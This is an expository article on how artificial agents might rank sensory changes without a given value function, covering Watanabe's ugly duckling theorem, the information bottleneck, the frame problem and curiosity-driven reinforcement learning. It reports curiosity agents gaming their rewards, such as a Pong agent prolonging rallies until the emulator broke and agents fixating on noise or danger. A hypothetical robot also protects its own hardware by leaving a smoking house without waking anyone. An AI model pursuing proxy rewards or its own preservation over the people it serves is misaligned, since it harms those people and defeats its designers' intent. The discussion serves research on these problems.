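# How artificial agents decide which sensory changes matter when no value function is given

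## Why sensor data alone does not say what matters

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that receives information through sensors and selects actions. Most agents have a stated purpose. A chess program has the rules for winning, and a thermostat has a target temperature. The purpose also determines which input matters, so a thermostat needs to track temperature but not the colour of the wallpaper. An agent with no stated purpose still receives input, often in enormous quantity, but nothing in the readings marks which changes are important. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy have proposed many ways to supply the missing ranking. Some reward the agent for surprise, for learning or for gaining control over its surroundings. Others copy the evolved alarm circuits in animal brains, or use a language model trained on human writing to rank the changes.

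### A robot and five changes

A household robot in a living room has a camera, a microphone, a battery gauge, a smoke sensor and an arm. Within about a second, five things change. A curtain moves in the draught. A radio loses its station and hisses. The battery falls from 20 to 19 per cent. The smoke reading rises from 2 to 3. A small lamp comes on because the robot has just pressed its switch. If nobody has told the robot what it is for, which of these changes should it attend to?

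Measuring sensory changes seems like a sensible start. Suppose a robot has kept a log for a month, and a curtain hangs so close to its camera that it disturbs a large part of the image.

| Change | Pixels altered | Times in the past month | Danger to the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain moves | 40% | 50,000 | None |
| Radio hisses | 0% | 1 | None |
| Battery falls from 20 to 19 | 0% | 60 | Slight: a dead robot raises no alarm |
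| Smoke reading rises from 2 to 3 | 0% | 30, mostly at breakfast | Possibly grave |
| Lamp comes on at the robot's press | 5% | 3 | None |

Which change ranks first depends on the measure. The curtain ranks first by pixel change but last by rarity, where the radio ranks first. The smoke ranks first by danger, with the battery some way behind. The lamp ranks first if the measure is how far the robot itself caused the change, and the battery ranks first if it is how soon the robot will shut down.

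The pixel counts and frequencies come from the camera and the log alone, but whoever filled in the danger column also had to know that smoke can precede fire and believe that a burning house is bad.

Even the frequency of an event depends on how the event is defined. The radio hissed once in the month, but it makes some sound every day, and the exact waveform of that hiss has never occurred before and never will again. The size of a change similarly depends on the unit of measurement. The smoke and battery readings each changed by one point, but the smoke reading would have changed by 1,000 if it were recorded in thousandths of a point.

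### The vocabulary of reward and value

An agent's observation stream is the sequence of sensor readings it receives, none of them labeled good, bad or important. Kuipers (2007), in *Sneaking Up On the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, describes it as a "firehose of experience" running at gigabits per second. In Kuipers's formal model, the agent receives a list of sensor values z(t) at each time t and sends out a list of motor commands u(t). The agent doesn't know the function that determines how the world, including its own body, changes in response, or the function that turns the state of the world into sensor readings. Anything it learns from experience must therefore come from patterns in z and u.

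In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent improves by acting and receiving feedback. The feedback is a reward, a number computed at each step that training pushes the agent to accumulate. A value function is an estimate, given or learned, of how much future reward will follow from a situation if the agent keeps acting in a certain way. Haas (2023) illustrates the difference between reward and value with coffee in *The Evaluative Mind*. Grinding the beans is not itself rewarding, but it has value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is rewarding. Similarly, a robot that loses points whenever the house burns would lose no points for a smoke reading of 3, but the situation would have low value if fires tend to follow.

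Haas points out that reward is easy to explain in machine learning, because a researcher designs it to convey what the agent should achieve. No one does this for animals. Haas quotes the neuroscientists Juechems and Summerfield, who call this problem the paradox of reward. On their account, the taste of an apple reaches the brain as one more sensory observation, and the animal must somehow infer its worth because the environment provides no explicit reward. The household robot faces the same problem, but without an animal's evolutionary history.

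An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own observations, actions and learning, with no outside task score. For example, a robot might earn a point whenever its predictions improve. Those predictions come from a world model, which the agent learns and uses to predict what it will observe next, usually given its action. Salience is the priority a change gets in an agent's attention, learning or action. A small physical change can be more salient than a large one. For the people in the house, a one-point rise in smoke is far more salient than a curtain that fills 40 per cent of the picture.

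An agent may lack a reward, a value function or a weighting of features, and people who call an agent "without values" often conflate the three. An agent without a reward has nothing to accumulate. A new robot with a penalty for fires has a reward but no value function yet, and it must learn from experience which situations lead to the penalty. A weighting of features determines which differences between readings count, and how much. A robot could multiply its smoke reading by a thousand and still have no reward. It would register even a trace of smoke but have no reason to prefer less smoke to more. Conversely, a robot with a fire penalty that treats smoke as one input among a million may need a great many fires to learn the connection between smoke and the penalty.

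Reinforcement learning solves only part of this problem. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish an agent's ability to evaluate its own behaviour from the origin of the standard it uses. A system trained on human-labelled examples can't evaluate its own behaviour and has no standard of its own. A controller such as a thermostat can track its distance from a target, and a reinforcement learner can also judge whole courses of action by their effects, including delayed ones. But in all three cases, someone outside the system chose the labels, target or reward. Rafiee and Sutton say that intrinsic rewards and related methods reduce this dependence, but they conclude that nobody has yet built an agent whose standards arise from its own organization.

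### The ugly duckling theorem

Without some standard for comparing changes, the robot cannot group the similar ones and attend to whichever fits no group. Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that a fully neutral comparison cannot find an odd one out. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because on a neutral count an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Blumson reconstructs the argument in detail in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, and a case with four objects is enough to show how it works.

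To keep the count short, this example leaves out the lamp and uses only the curtain, the radio, the battery and the smoke. A predicate is any condition that a thing either meets or fails, so each predicate here can be identified by which of the four changes meet it. "Comes through the microphone" selects only the radio, while "bears on safety" selects the battery and the smoke. Since each change can either meet a predicate or fail it, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates, including the one that all four meet and the one that none meets.

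How many do the smoke and the battery share? Both must be in. The curtain may be in or out, and so may the radio, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities:

- smoke and battery
- smoke, battery and curtain
- smoke, battery and radio
- all four changes

The smoke and the curtain also share 4 predicates, since a predicate that includes both can include or exclude each of the other two changes, the battery and the radio. Of the 16 predicates, any two changes share 4, each meets 4 that the other fails, and both fail the remaining 4. If resemblance is the number of predicates both changes meet divided by the number that at least one meets, every pair scores 4/12, or one third. In general, n objects give 2ⁿ predicates, and any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of them. For all five of the robot's changes, that makes 32 predicates, of which each pair shares 8.

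A sensory change would stand out only if it had less in common with the other changes than they have with each other. No change does by this measure, so none is more notable than the rest.

It is hard to find a rule that excludes predicates such as "is either the smoke or the curtain" without relying on a prior sense of which predicates matter, even though most people's first reaction is that these are not real properties. Blumson tries several rules. Keeping only the predicates that something actually meets changes nothing, because every shared predicate survives. Keeping only the most specific ones leaves any two things with nothing in common, so resemblance is again the same for every pair, now zero. The philosopher David Armstrong allowed combinations such as "red and square" but excluded negations and either-or properties. Blumson shows that under those rules each thing has at most one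 property, so resemblance is again zero. The bad predicates can't be identified by their grammar either, because "red" is a single word but covers everything that is scarlet, crimson or maroon.

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, grouped the ugly duckling theorem with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to green things before some future date and to blue things afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone give no reason to prefer "green" to "grue".

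Blumson's solution is to keep all the predicates but weight them unequally. If "bears on safety" has a weight of 10 and the other fifteen each have a weight of 1, the smoke and the battery share a weight of 13 out of 21, while the smoke and the curtain share 4 out of 21. The smoke is now grouped with the battery and not with the curtain. But the weight of 10 did not come from the sensor readings. If it had been given to "is smoke or curtain" instead, the smoke and the curtain would have formed the group.

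Goodman thought the weights reflect what is important to somebody. David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, which would make the weights facts about the world that we could discover. Blumson leaves that dispute open. Even if Lewis is right, this helps the robot little, because his main examples of natural properties are things like the charge and mass of particles, and ranking things by charge and mass does not put a smoke reading above a curtain.

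The theorem applies when all predicates count equally, but no engineer builds a working system that way. Any practical measure of similarity contains weights, even if nobody chose them. If a robot adds up the differences across a million pixels and one smoke gauge, vision contributes a million terms to the total and smoke contributes one.

### The information bottleneck

Shannon's information theory measures how many bits a message carries, not what the message is worth to its recipient. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) tried to add relevance to the theory. Earlier work on lossy compression required a distortion function, a rule for how bad each kind of error is. Tishby and colleagues objected that choosing this function arbitrarily means choosing arbitrarily which features to keep. For speech, nobody can write down the correct function, because what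 matters in a sound depends on the listener's auditory system and early experience.

They replaced the distortion function with a second variable. Let X be the data, here the robot's readings. Let T be a compressed summary of X. Let Y be the variable to which the data are relevant. The mutual information I(A;B) is the average number of bits that knowing A reveals about B, and it is zero when the two are independent. The method looks for the summary that minimizes

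I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

The objective penalizes I(X;T), the amount of detail about the readings that the summary keeps, and rewards I(T;Y), the amount of information the summary provides about Y. The number β sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. At β = 0 only the penalty remains, so the best summary lumps all readings together. As β grows, the best summary keeps finer distinctions, provided that they help with Y.

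Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best summary. The probability of assigning reading x to summary value t is

p(t|x) = [p(t) / Z(x,β)] · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

Here Z only makes the probabilities add up to one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the forecast of Y from the reading with the forecast from the summary. Two readings therefore tend to be grouped together when they lead to similar forecasts of Y, however different they look. This is an advance on the situation in the duckling theorem, because the method uses Y to compute a similarity measure that a designer would otherwise have to invent.

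A small example shows this dependence. Suppose smoke is either high or low and the curtain is either moving or still, with all four combinations equally likely, so recording both takes 2 bits. The fire alarm will sound exactly when smoke is high, and the window is open exactly when the curtain moves. β is 2, and the lowest score is best.

| What the summary keeps | Cost I(X;T) | Score when Y is the alarm | Score when Y is the window |
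|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoke only | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Curtain only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The best summary keeps the smoke and discards the curtain when Y is the alarm, and does the reverse when Y is the window. The readings, the formula and the value of β are the same in both cases.

Tishby and colleagues take the joint distribution of X and Y as given. In their example, X is a speech recording, and Y could be the transcript or the speaker's identity. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) states that correlations with Y implicitly define which features are relevant. Better compression cannot make up for a poor choice of Y. As *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) explains, a summary can never carry more information about Y than the original data did.

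### How far structure in the data goes

Defenders of learning from raw data can reasonably reply that real observation streams are full of structure. The pixels of the curtain move together, the lamp responds to the switch, and daylight returns every morning. A learner can prefer features that help it predict or compress the stream, and a contrived grouping such as "smoke or curtain" will usually do neither well. In the information bottleneck, the learner can take Y to be the future of its own stream, so no outsider has to label anything. Tishby and colleagues count prediction among the special cases of their principle, and *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) applies the method to optimal prediction.

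Robots have learned a good deal this way. Kuipers reports work with Pierce in which a robot began with uninterpreted sensors and motors and learned usable control laws from regularities in its own experience. Later work with Modayil produced methods for picking out objects in the sensory stream, tracking them, and learning actions to perform on them. A learner that favours predictive features avoids the ugly duckling theorem's assumption that all features count equally, and this much of the reply seems correct to me.

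A learner with only sensor data ranks information by how much it helps predict later readings. Suppose a robot must summarize its current readings to forecast the next minute. A curtain sways with a steady rhythm across 40 per cent of its camera image, so a few bits about where the curtain is in its swing improve the forecast of a huge number of pixels. A few bits about smoke improve the forecast of one gauge. If the summary can hold only a few bits, it keeps the curtain and drops the smoke. Exact compression, by contrast, uses more bits for a second of hiss than for a second of speech, because noise has no pattern to exploit.

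A robot could also judge a sensory change by how well it predicts readings further into the future. A robot that had lived through many fires would then learn to track smoke, because smoke sometimes precedes fire and a fire would change every reading the robot has. But a robot that has never met a fire has no such correlation in its data, and it needs the warning most. Even the experienced robot would track fires for the same reason it tracks sunsets, because many readings change afterwards. Predictive accuracy also gives the robot no reason to prefer one outcome to another, since a forecast that smoke will rise counts as much as an equally accurate forecast that it will fall. A robot whose sensors have burned out receives a blank stream, which is perfectly predictable. Active inference, a theory that writes an agent's preferences into its expectations, is one attempt to supply the missing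 preferences.

Kuipers's account suggests that natural selection shaped what matters to animals, even though they seem to get this from the processes that find structure in their sensory data. Some of the processes that interpret the senses are innate and evolved over time, and an animal whose model of the world diverges too far from the facts does not survive. A robot has no such evolutionary history unless an engineer simulates one.

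### The frame problem

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named a related difficulty in artificial intelligence, the frame problem. In its original form, it is a problem in logic. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, illustrates it with a switch and a lamp. A program that reasons by strict deduction needs an axiom stating that pressing the switch changes the lamp's illumination. It also needs an axiom stating that this action does not change who owns the lamp, because otherwise it cannot deduce that the owner stays the same. These statements of non-change are called frame axioms. With 20 actions and 100 properties, a programmer would have to write nearly 2,000 of them.

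The usual remedy is a default rule that a property persists unless there is evidence that something changed it. Classical logic cannot express such a rule because it never lets a new fact cancel an old conclusion, so researchers developed logics that allow retraction. A naive default rule can still permit the wrong conclusion. In the Yale shooting problem, somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. The rule permits the conclusion that Fred died, but it equally permits the conclusion that the gun unloaded itself during the wait. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the technical problem is now more or less solved.

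Philosophers interpreted the frame problem more broadly, as the question of how an agent can act on what is relevant without first examining everything that is not. *Cognitive Wheels* (Dennett, 1984) illustrates this with a robot whose spare battery sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out without realizing that this also brings out the bomb, which is on the same wagon. A second robot deduces the side effects of its plans, but the bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third can tag implications as irrelevant, but its bomb explodes while it is still listing the thousands it should ignore.

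Relevance depends on the task, so telling an agent to attend to relevant changes does not tell it which ones matter. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. The change that matters is that it can now fill the cup if its job is to make tea, or that a patch of shelf is now bare if its job is to clean the cupboard. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, argued that this leads to a regress, because an agent must pick out the relevant features to recognize the context, but needs a broader context to pick out those features. One response is that people also overlook things, so a machine needs only a decent rule of thumb about where to stop looking. Jerry Fodor answered that somebody still has to specify where the rule should make the machine stop.

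Fodor also proposed calling any particle a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on. Switching the refrigerator off then changes every particle in the universe, so that none is a fridgeon any longer. The assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged therefore holds only for a suitable choice of predicates.

Lormand records that several AI researchers, including Drew McDermott and Hayes, protested that the philosophers' wider issues had no connection with the original problem. Hayes added that anyone building a reasoning program has plenty of practical grounds for choosing "green" over "grue". Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, replies that the builder has already chosen the right categories and merely transfers them to the machine. Hayes and McDermott have a case about the history of the original problem, but Seager's reply is stronger for an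 agent that must find its own categories. Some of Seager's evidence is dated, such as the language model GPT-3 naming Queen Elizabeth as the American president in 1600, a mistake that later models easily avoid. Their success suggests that a machine can learn a good deal about relevance from human writing, which already reflects human interests.

Dennett's robots also had an easier problem than the robot in the living room. Their designers had already decided that the battery was worth saving, so the robots only had to work out what was relevant to saving it.

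### What fills the gap

Sensor data does not rank changes by importance, and whatever supplies that ranking also shapes what the agent comes to pursue. The ranking therefore matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers and users intend. An agent's categories can differ from people's without anyone noticing. Seager describes an image classifier that correctly labelled pictures of a volcano, foxes and an ambulance, then labelled all of them as mushrooms after changes almost invisible to people. It had been sorting by features that usually overlapped with human categories. An agent's goals can also differ from what people intend. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance should mean for an artificial agent, and offer battery charge, intact hardware and learned competence as candidates. Each would make the household robot respond differently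 when the smoke reading rises. A robot built to protect its charge might head for the charging dock, one built to protect its hardware might leave the house without waking anyone, and one built to preserve its competence might stay where it is and keep practising with the lamp.

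## Rewarding surprise: prediction-error curiosity and the noisy television

Without a value function to rank sensory changes, an agent can treat the changes it failed to predict as the ones that matter. It compares each prediction of its world model with the next sensor reading and receives the size of the difference, called the prediction error, as an intrinsic reward. Machine-learning researchers call this curiosity. It leads the agent to places where its model can still improve, but some errors persist however much the agent learns.

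### Schmidhuber's two networks

Jürgen Schmidhuber published the idea in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). The design has two neural networks, a world model and a controller that chooses actions. In *Unsupervised Minimax* (2019), he describes them as opponents in a game. Training adjusts the world model to reduce its prediction errors and the controller to choose actions that increase them.

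Suppose the household robot presses the lamp switch for the first time. Its model predicts that the picture will stay the same, but the lamp comes on, and the large error rewards the controller for pressing. After a few more presses the model predicts the light correctly and the reward disappears, so the controller moves on to something else. Schmidhuber called this last stage boredom. In the original version, one output unit learned to predict the size of the model's error, and the controller learned to choose actions that increased that unit's output.

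In a second paper that year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber pointed out that if part of the environment is random, the model keeps making errors there, and the controller keeps collecting reward although the model will never improve. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the standard example of an agent stuck in front of a television showing white noise. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error, which became a separate line of research.

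### Why a coin never becomes boring

A fair coin shows why more learning doesn't help. Suppose the robot can flip one, and its model must predict the result as a number, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. If the model predicts q, the squared error is (1 − q)² after heads and q² after tails. The average is

½(1 − q)² + ½q² = ¼ + (q − ½)²

The term (q − ½)² measures how wrong the model is about the coin, and learning removes it by moving q to ½. The ¼ does not depend on q, so learning cannot reduce it. Even with a perfect model of the coin, the robot gets a reward of ¼ on every flip. The lamp comes on at every press, so its error is (1 − q)², which falls to zero as q approaches 1. An agent that accumulates reward will therefore end up flipping the coin.

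Raw prediction error adds together uncertainty that more data would remove, usually called epistemic, and uncertainty that more data would not remove, usually called aleatoric. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, call the aleatoric part the irreducible noise floor.

Prediction-error agents are drawn to noise whichever error measure is used. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines the reward as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. With a perfect model, the average surprisal equals the entropy of the event, so the agent seeks out whatever has the highest entropy. A fair coin gives an average reward of 1 bit per flip, a television that jumps to one of eight equally likely channels gives 3 bits per jump, and a screen of static gives far more. Even in an environment with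 no randomness, a model makes persistent errors if it is too small or lacks information it needs.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

For many years these ideas were hard to apply to camera images, because most of what changes from one image to the next is difficult to predict and unimportant. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict the position of every leaf, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels could watch a tree indefinitely.

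Pathak and colleagues divided sources of change into three kinds: things the agent can control, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as a car driven by someone else), and things it cannot control and that do not affect it (such as leaves moving in a breeze). A good measure of surprise should cover the first two kinds and ignore the third. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module is designed to learn this distinction from the agent's own experience.

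An encoder network φ turns each observation s into a list of 288 numbers, its features. An inverse model uses the features of two successive observations, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁), to predict which action aₜ the agent took between them. The agent's actions are recorded, so the prediction can be checked without any outside label. The inverse model's error trains both the inverse model and the encoder, so the encoder learns to keep information that helps identify the action. The lamp is useful evidence that the household robot pressed the switch, but the curtain moves whatever the robot does, so representing it does not improve the prediction.

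A forward model works in the other direction. It receives φ(sₜ) and the action, and it predicts the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁). The reward is the squared error of that prediction, with a constant η to set its scale:

rₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a maze of nine rooms built on the video game Doom. The agent earned one point for finding a vest and nothing for anything else. When it started about 270 steps from the vest, the curious agent learned to find it every time, while the same learning algorithm without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent reached a perfect score in 66 per cent of runs. An agent whose curiosity was based on errors in predicting raw pixels failed in every run from that distance.

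They then replaced 40 per cent of the picture with white noise, the same share that the curtain fills in the robot's camera view. In the 270-step task, the agent with the module still got a perfect score. The pixel-based agent, which had solved the task without the noise, struggled.

The module is less convincing on the middle category, things that affect the agent but that it cannot control. The encoder is trained only to help predict which action the agent took. Smoke from a faulty socket could destroy the robot, but it doesn't help predict whether the robot has just turned left or right, so nothing in the training leads the encoder to keep it. Burda and colleagues list as a potential weakness of inverse-model features that they may leave out important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

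### Playing without a score

In the large-scale study, Pathak and his co-authors tested how much agents could learn with curiosity as their only reward. They used 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari 2600 games. The agents received neither the score nor any signal that a game had ended. The researchers withheld the end-of-game signal because it reveals the task. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, for example, rewarding an agent with one point for every moment it stays alive is enough to produce a high score. They used the score only afterwards, to measure what the agents had learned.

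Agents with inverse-model features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and agents with features from a network with fixed random weights did so in 70 per cent. Curiosity about raw pixels worked poorly everywhere. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent trained on 2,048 simultaneous copies of the game discovered 11 levels.

In Breakout, an agent rewarded for surprise scores well because each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar opening wall. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lay out their games so that new sights reward progress. If so, the designers had already built a ranking of what matters into the environment, and the agents followed it. An environment that nobody has arranged in this way, such as a living room, has no such ranking for an agent to follow.

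In several games, seeking surprise did not lead to high scores. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes a Pong agent that tried to prolong the rally against the computer opponent instead of winning. When one agent controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the Atari emulator malfunctioned. The agent in a bowling game did score well, but OpenAI attributes this to the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably after a strike.

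### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues did not see agents trapped by randomness in these games, so they built an environment to produce the effect. They started with a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned one point. With only that point to learn from, the agent did not find the goal in any trial. With curiosity added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

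The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which switched it to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning with both inverse-model features and random features. Some agents eventually reached the goal consistently, but only after much longer training.

The television defeats inverse-model features, although white noise over 40 per cent of the picture did not, because the agent causes the channel to change. The white noise changed at every step whatever the agent did, so it carried no information about the agent's action and the encoder could drop it. A change of channel, however, is strong evidence that the agent pressed the button. The encoder handles each picture separately, so the inverse model can detect the change only if the features carry some information about what is on the screen. The forward model must then predict the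 features of a randomly selected channel, which it can't do.

Inverse-model features thus filter out leaves, flickering light and static on a television the agent cannot control. They still include random outcomes that the agent causes, such as the result of flipping a coin or pressing a button with a random effect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the same weakness and cites the remote-control experiment as the demonstration.

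In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) later measured how much random noise can reduce exploration. They used a standard test in which a car moves back and forth in a valley, and divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins. They then added an action that freezes the car and replaces its sensor readings with random numbers. An agent with inverse-model features visited 91 per cent of the bins without that action and 13 per cent with it.

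### Counting and random network distillation

An agent can also measure surprise by how rarely it has met a situation. In a small world, it can keep a count n for each state and give itself a bonus such as 1/n or 1/√n. Once a coin has landed on each side a thousand times, the agent gets almost no bonus for another flip, even though the result is still unpredictable. Counting reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, but a camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would stay at one.

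Pseudo-counts extend the idea to images. The agent learns a model of how probable each observation is and checks how much that probability rises after one more sighting. If ρ is the probability before and ρ′ the probability after, the pseudo-count is

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If an observation made up 2 of the first 100, then ρ is 2/100 and ρ′ is 3/101, and the formula gives exactly 2. With a model that generalizes, an image the agent has never seen can have a count above zero if it resembles familiar ones.

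*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a simpler way to get a similar result. A target network f, whose weights are random and never trained, turns any observation x into a list of numbers that mean nothing in themselves. A second network, the predictor f̂, learns to produce the same list from the same observation. The reward is the predictor's squared error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

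The predictor copies the target well on observations like those in its training data and badly on others, so its error measures how unfamiliar an observation is. The researchers checked this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, using a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The more examples of the other digit the mixture contained, the smaller the predictor's error on new examples of that digit.

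The method avoids the coin problem because the predictor receives the observation after the coin has landed and doesn't have to forecast it. Heads and tails each have a fixed target output, so the reward disappears once the predictor has learned both. The same holds for a television with a limited number of channels. Static is harder because every frame is new, so the reward fades only if the predictor generalizes from old static to new.

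In the valley experiment, the random readings cut the share of bins that random network distillation visited from 45.5 to 28 per cent, so OpenAI's description of the method as "immune to the noisy-TV problem" was too strong. The drop was much larger with inverse-model features, but random network distillation explored only half as much as they did without the random readings.

### Montezuma's Revenge

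The best-known test of these methods was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player searches 24 rooms on the first level for keys and treasure. Points can lie hundreds of steps apart, so an agent that acts at random rarely finds any. Burda and colleagues trained three agents on 1.97 billion frames. All three were rewarded for the score, and two also received a curiosity bonus. One bonus came from random network distillation, and the other rewarded errors in predicting the next observation. They ran the same comparison on other games with sparse rewards.

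| Game | Random network distillation | Next-observation error | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one long run found all of them. Even with no access to the score, agents consistently found more than half.

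The score of 400 is a noisy-TV failure caused by randomness in the game's controls. To stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves, the researchers used a controller that sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one. An agent at the edge of a room therefore cannot predict whether its next step will take it into the neighbouring room, where the whole picture is different. The agent with the next-observation bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms.

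Later work has changed how these 2018 results are interpreted. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm and trained each version for the same time. On Montezuma's Revenge, random network distillation and two older pseudo-count methods all averaged close to 5,000 points. On six other games known for difficult exploration, no bonus was visibly better than occasionally taking a random action. Across 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them by about as much on others. Taïga and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent progress may have come from better networks, and that the field had focused too much on one game.

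Taïga and colleagues cite a 2019 system by Ecoffet and colleagues that scored 400,000 points in the game, far above human level. A method from Hou and colleagues that rewards learning progress also learned faster than random network distillation, beginning to score within 20 million steps rather than 50 million.

### Familiar ground and rare dangers

Even without noise, surprise wears off, sometimes before the agent has found what lies beyond a familiar place. Pathak and colleagues' Mario agent learned to cross more than 30 per cent of the first level but no further, because crossing a pit at 38 per cent requires a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent fell in every time, so it never received any reward for the new ground on the other side.

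Further training on the third level made the agent perform worse. An agent trained only on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third. After 1.5 million more training steps on the third level, with curiosity as the only reward, the average fell to 98. The agent had met an obstacle it could not pass, and everything before the obstacle had become predictable. It could reach new places only by crossing this familiar stretch, which now gave almost no reward to learn from, so its skill decayed.

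Montezuma's Revenge poses a similar problem over a longer time. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last room lies behind two doors. To reach it, a player has to walk past two easier doors and save the keys. Opening a door earns points immediately, and the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points. The agents found the right strategy only rarely and by accident.

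A novelty bonus can also draw agents towards danger. Once the distillation agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often started jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which keeps the bonus high. When this behaviour goes wrong in a game, the agent loses a life and starts again.

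### What surprise makes of the five changes

The household robot's ranking depends on which version of surprise its designer installs. The last column of the table shows 1/√n, with n taken from the robot's log for the past month.

| Change | Error in raw sensor readings | Error in inverse-model features | Count bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain moves | High for as long as the draught is irregular | Near zero | 0.004 |
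| Radio hisses | High for as long as it hisses | Near zero | 1.00 |
| Battery falls from 20 to 19 | Near zero | Near zero | 0.13 |
| Smoke reading rises from 2 to 3 | Small, a single gauge | Near zero | 0.18 |
| Lamp comes on at the robot's press | High for the first few presses | High for the first few presses | 0.58 |

With raw readings, either the curtain or the radio ranks first, depending on how the designer weighs pixels against sound samples. With inverse-model features, the lamp ranks first until the robot has learned what the switch does, and after that nothing in the room produces much reward. If the robot could turn the radio's dial and get a different burst of noise each time, the radio would rank first and stay there. Counting also puts the radio first, with smoke third. Random network distillation would give roughly the same order, except that a single smoke gauge among a million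 pixels has little effect on its error.

Surprise works better in a real emergency. A smoke reading of 50, which the robot has never recorded, would have the highest count bonus of anything in the house. That bonus is useful for triggering attention, but as a reward it would encourage the robot to be near smoke, and it would be just as large if the robot had started the fire. The bonus also shrinks with experience, so a robot that had seen enough fires to predict them accurately would receive almost no reward for noticing the next one.

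## Rewarding learning progress

Learning progress is the rate at which an agent's predictions or skills improve. It is zero for things the agent already predicts well and for things it will never predict, so rewarding it favours whatever the agent is currently getting better at. This gives the agent no reason to stay with static, whereas a reward for prediction errors would keep drawing it back because its errors there never shrink.

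### Three error curves

Suppose the household robot can look at a blank wall, listen to radio static or practise reaching with its arm. After each hour it spends on an activity, the robot records its average prediction error for that activity.

| Hours of practice | Error: wall | Error: static | Error: arm | Arm's progress in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.80 | – |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
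| 2 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A robot rewarded for error chooses the static, where its error is 0.90, over its arm, where its error starts at 0.80, and never leaves. A robot rewarded for progress earns nothing from the wall or the static, because its error there doesn't fall. It practises with its arm for five hours and then needs something new to learn. Its total reward from the arm is the fall in its error, 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, however quickly it learns.

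In practice, however, errors fluctuate by chance. The error on static might be 0.93 in one hour and 0.88 in the next, which looks like progress of 0.05. Most work on learning progress since 1991 has tried to distinguish such chance drops from real improvement.

### Schmidhuber's confidence module

Schmidhuber's solution in 1991 was to add a second learner, the confidence module, which predicts how large the world model's error will be for a given input. After each observation, both learners adjust. The reward is the fall in the confidence module's estimate:

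r = (expected error before the adjustment) − (expected error after it)

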